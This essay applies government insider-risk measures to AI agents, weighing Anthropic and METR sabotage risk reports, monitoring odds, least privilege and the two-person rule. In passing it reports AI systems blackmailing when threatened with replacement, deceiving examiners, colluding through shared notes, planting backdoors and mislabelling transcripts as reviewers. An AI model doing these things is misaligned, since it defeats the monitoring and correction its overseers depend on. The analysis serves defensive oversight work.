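A stolen database does the same damage whether an employee or an agent copied it, so the case for including AI models in insider-risk programmes does not depend on whether they resemble people. An agency that would vet, monitor and restrict an employee with access to the database needs a good reason to give an agent the same access without any of these precautions. A lack of observed misbehaviour by the agent is not a good enough reason, because agencies also vet people who have never misbehaved.

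Differences in memory or the number of copies hardly affect this argument, because they don't change how sensitive the data is, whom the agency has to warn after a leak, or which passwords it has to replace. They do matter when the agency estimates how likely an attack is, looks for one in progress, or chooses a way to prevent it. "Functionally indistinguishable" therefore fairly describes the damage a model could do, but it is a poor guide to choosing defences.

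Pistillo and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that agencies adapt the human measures instead of copying them. They want agencies to test each model adversarially in conditions like those of its intended job, monitor it continuously, and block harmful actions promptly. They also want controls to limit the damage if a model gets past the tests and monitors.

The proposed programme would define in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model from access. Disqualifying a model means removing every copy of it, which an agency might hesitate to do if hundreds of thousands of staff relied on it. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale after the Hugging Face attack. For the rule to be credible, the agency needs a replacement model ready before it has to enforce the rule.

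The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, made a similar argument in its 2025 paper *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. The paper defines an insider as a person who betrays trust, and observes that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". It separates pre-trust measures, such as vetting before an organisation grants access, from in-trust measures, such as continuous monitoring afterwards. Both need support from what it calls foundations, which include governance and risk management.

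RUSI also predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. This is plausible for an agent that has read about how the monitoring works, but an agent usually gets little of the feedback it would need to learn to avoid it. The prediction seems more plausible for organisations that don't read their records.

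### Anthropic's assessments of particular models

Anthropic tries to work out how dangerous a particular model is, whereas a policy based on access treats every model in the same job alike. Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, finalised that October. The company considered the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reached much the same conclusion in February 2026.

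In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating from very low to low. Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which The Next Web reports Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic gave the same rating in September when it released its next models.

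The August report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it could sabotage safety research, copy its weights to an outside computer, or undermine decisions within a major government. Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, appearing across many tasks, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. The company then assesses how likely each kind is, how much harm it might do, and whether anyone would stop it in time.

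Much of the argument depends on logging. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. Most of the later claims depend on this one, because finding no sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw. If the company's tests and monitors would expose such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would expose it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. The break-ins that Anthropic missed for months are a reason to be cautious about assuming 90%, although its usual monitoring was off at the time. When the August report came out, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

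The report's argument about rare attacks has four steps and applies to most harm that Anthropic could still reverse. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would probably notice at least one, and Anthropic would probably then prevent the harm. If each step is 90% likely given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66% (0.9⁴).

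The chain is weaker if the copies all use a method that the monitors miss. It also doesn't work for an attack that needs to succeed only once, and Anthropic argues separately that it would probably prevent irreversible harm. The company is less confident about pervasive misalignment, which would affect copies in many jobs. It calls this very unlikely, but rates the resulting harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

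Anthropic's earlier reports relied partly on models' limited memory and communication. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) listed limits on the spread of complex plans as a mitigation, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview considered the same limits in April. A few months later, OpenAI's agents spread complex plans through a package store. Two of the eight dangers in the August report would not need a message board, since a model could help a later model by hiding a backdoor in code or tampering with training data.

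A model's chances to practise come mainly from Anthropic's own tests. The company lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. It also argues that current models are not capable enough to get every step of a catastrophic plan right. This argument is more convincing if a model has only one try than if it can rehearse the difficult steps.

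These reports would only partly answer an agency's questions. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own internal use, but rates the mitigations for customers' use as only "somewhat likely" to work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise concerns agents that the developers use internally. A government department would still have to assess its own network, data and monitors.

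Anthropic is judging its own products, so outside reviews are important. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low. METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but found several supporting claims weak and worried most about evaluation awareness.

METR's review of the August argument about misalignment drew on less information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the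 risk is low.

METR had much fuller access when it reviewed a different section of the report, on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Vetting

Vetting relies on past conduct predicting future conduct, and on the person who passed the check being the one who comes to work. US agencies judge applicants for security clearances by common guidelines on matters such as debts and foreign ties. A model has no debts to check, but testers can examine the exact weights the agency will run. An agency that hires 1,000 people has to investigate each of them, whereas one assessment of a model covers every copy, so any error in the assessment also applies to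 every copy.

A background check is useful partly because much of the evidence, such as whether the candidate paid his bills on time, dates from before he applied, so he can't prepare for it as he can for an interview. The nearest equivalent for a model is a set of transcripts from ordinary work, which the model is less likely to have mistaken for a test. Anthropic uses a related kind of evidence when it argues from its experience with earlier models, but this helps only as far as the new model's training resembles theirs.

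People can change after they pass a check, which is why the US government now vets much of its workforce continuously. A model's weights change only when somebody updates them, so an operator can repeat its tests after each update, provided the developer announces it. New tools, instructions or shared folders are also reasons to repeat the tests, because the same weights may behave differently in a new setting.

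### Punishment

Deterrence depends on an attacker expecting to suffer if caught, wanting to avoid this, and still being around when it happens. A copy of a model normally stops running when its task ends, so threatening to dismiss it has very little deterrent effect. A model might still care whether all its copies are withdrawn or its weights are changed, but threatening this could make it behave worse, as the prospect of replacement did in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

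The agents in the July attack expected a penalty and responded by trying to deceive the imagined examiner instead of following the rules. Human offenders also hide what they have done, but the fear of prison stops some people from offending at all. Nobody has shown that a comparable threat works reliably on models.

Punishing one employee can also warn others who hear about it. Shutting down one copy of a model cannot warn other copies unless the news reaches their training data or context window. A developer that already plans to retrain the model can try to remove the harmful tendency directly.

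### Signs of personal stress

Insider-risk programmes also look for employees in trouble. Pistillo and colleagues include early intervention with people CISA describes as "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". This assumes that an insider's problems develop slowly enough for colleagues to notice, and that the signs differ from those shown by the many people who have money worries or get divorced and never betray anyone. The evidence is weak even for people. RUSI acknowledges that security staff struggle to identify valid warning signs in employees, and considers it even harder to know what to look for in AI.

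A copy has no life outside its task, but the task can put it under pressure, as the impossible tasks in July did. An operator could therefore monitor the work for repeated failures, blocked requests, or an agent that keeps running long after it should have finished. These signs will produce many false alarms, since difficult tasks are common and most agents that fail at them do nothing harmful. But the operator can respond easily by stopping the run, supplying the missing file, or giving the agent an accepted way to report that the task is impossible.

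Closer monitoring of people has legal limits. Help Net Security reports that privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents in the Trellix survey, named by 46% of respondents. An operator can usually read an AI agent's transcripts with fewer restrictions, although the transcripts may contain private information about the people the agent works for.

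### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each user gets only the access needed for the task. This protection depends very little on the insider's character. A coding agent that cannot open the payroll system cannot leak salaries from it, whether it is malicious, confused or following instructions hidden in a web page. But the organisation must know what access the task requires, and its access controls must withstand an agent that may be very good at finding software flaws.

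Of the insider-risk measures designed for people, limiting access needs the least adaptation, and operators can apply it more strictly to agents than to staff. A company can create a login for a single agent run and cancel it when the run ends, whereas issuing an employee new permissions every hour would be impractical. Many organisations instead let an agent work with an employee's own permissions, so it can reach everything the employee can, including systems unrelated to its task.

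Parallel copies of a model can have far more access together than any one copy has alone. Suppose a company runs forty copies as agents, each with access to a different project. Together they can read all forty projects, and if they can also leave notes for one another, they can use all of that material in one plan. Forty employees could pool their access too, but they would have to trust one another first. An operator should therefore add up the permissions of all copies of a model, as well as reviewing each agent's login.

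### Two people or two copies

The two-person rule requires two people to approve or carry out a dangerous action together. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, and software companies use a milder version when they require a second engineer to approve a change to important code. The rule depends on the two people being independent and on a corrupt one facing a risk in trying to recruit the other.

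If two people each have an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, both are corrupt in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Suppose a model also has a 1% chance of being corrupt, meaning that its copies would approve a harmful action. If two copies always share that disposition, both are corrupt in one case in 100, so the second approval adds no protection.

Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. If the correlation between two reviewers is ρ and each has probability p of being corrupt, both are corrupt with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises this probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Two people who trained together or report to the same dishonest manager are also not fully independent. Two models from different developers may be less correlated than two copies of one model, but their training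 data and methods may still be similar.

Failures are also distributed differently across an organisation. An organisation with 10,000 pairs of independent employees should expect about one corrupt pair, whereas one with 10,000 pairs of identical copies of a model has a 99% chance that every pair is sound and a 1% chance that every pair is corrupt. Checking a few pairs more carefully would probably miss a single corrupt pair of employees, but it could reveal a fault shared by all the copies, provided the check doesn't rely on another copy of the same model.

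A second copy of a model can catch mistakes that vary from run to run, such as a wrong file name or a forgotten test, but it is much less useful against a tendency both copies share. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review might find gaps in the reasoning, but it offers little protection against a flaw that Claude shares with the models it is assessing. A model can also review dishonestly. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

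Pairing the model with a human reviewer removes most of the correlation, but people get tired and trust work that is usually good. If the model is corrupt 1% of the time and the reviewer wrongly approves 30% of harmful changes, a harmful change gets through about once in 330 cases. That rate is more than three times better than with a second identical copy as the reviewer, but about thirty times worse than with two independent people who are each corrupt 1% of the time and otherwise make no mistakes. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of changes a day will probably miss more than 30% of the harmful ones, so an organisation would do better to save human approval for the few actions it cannot undo.
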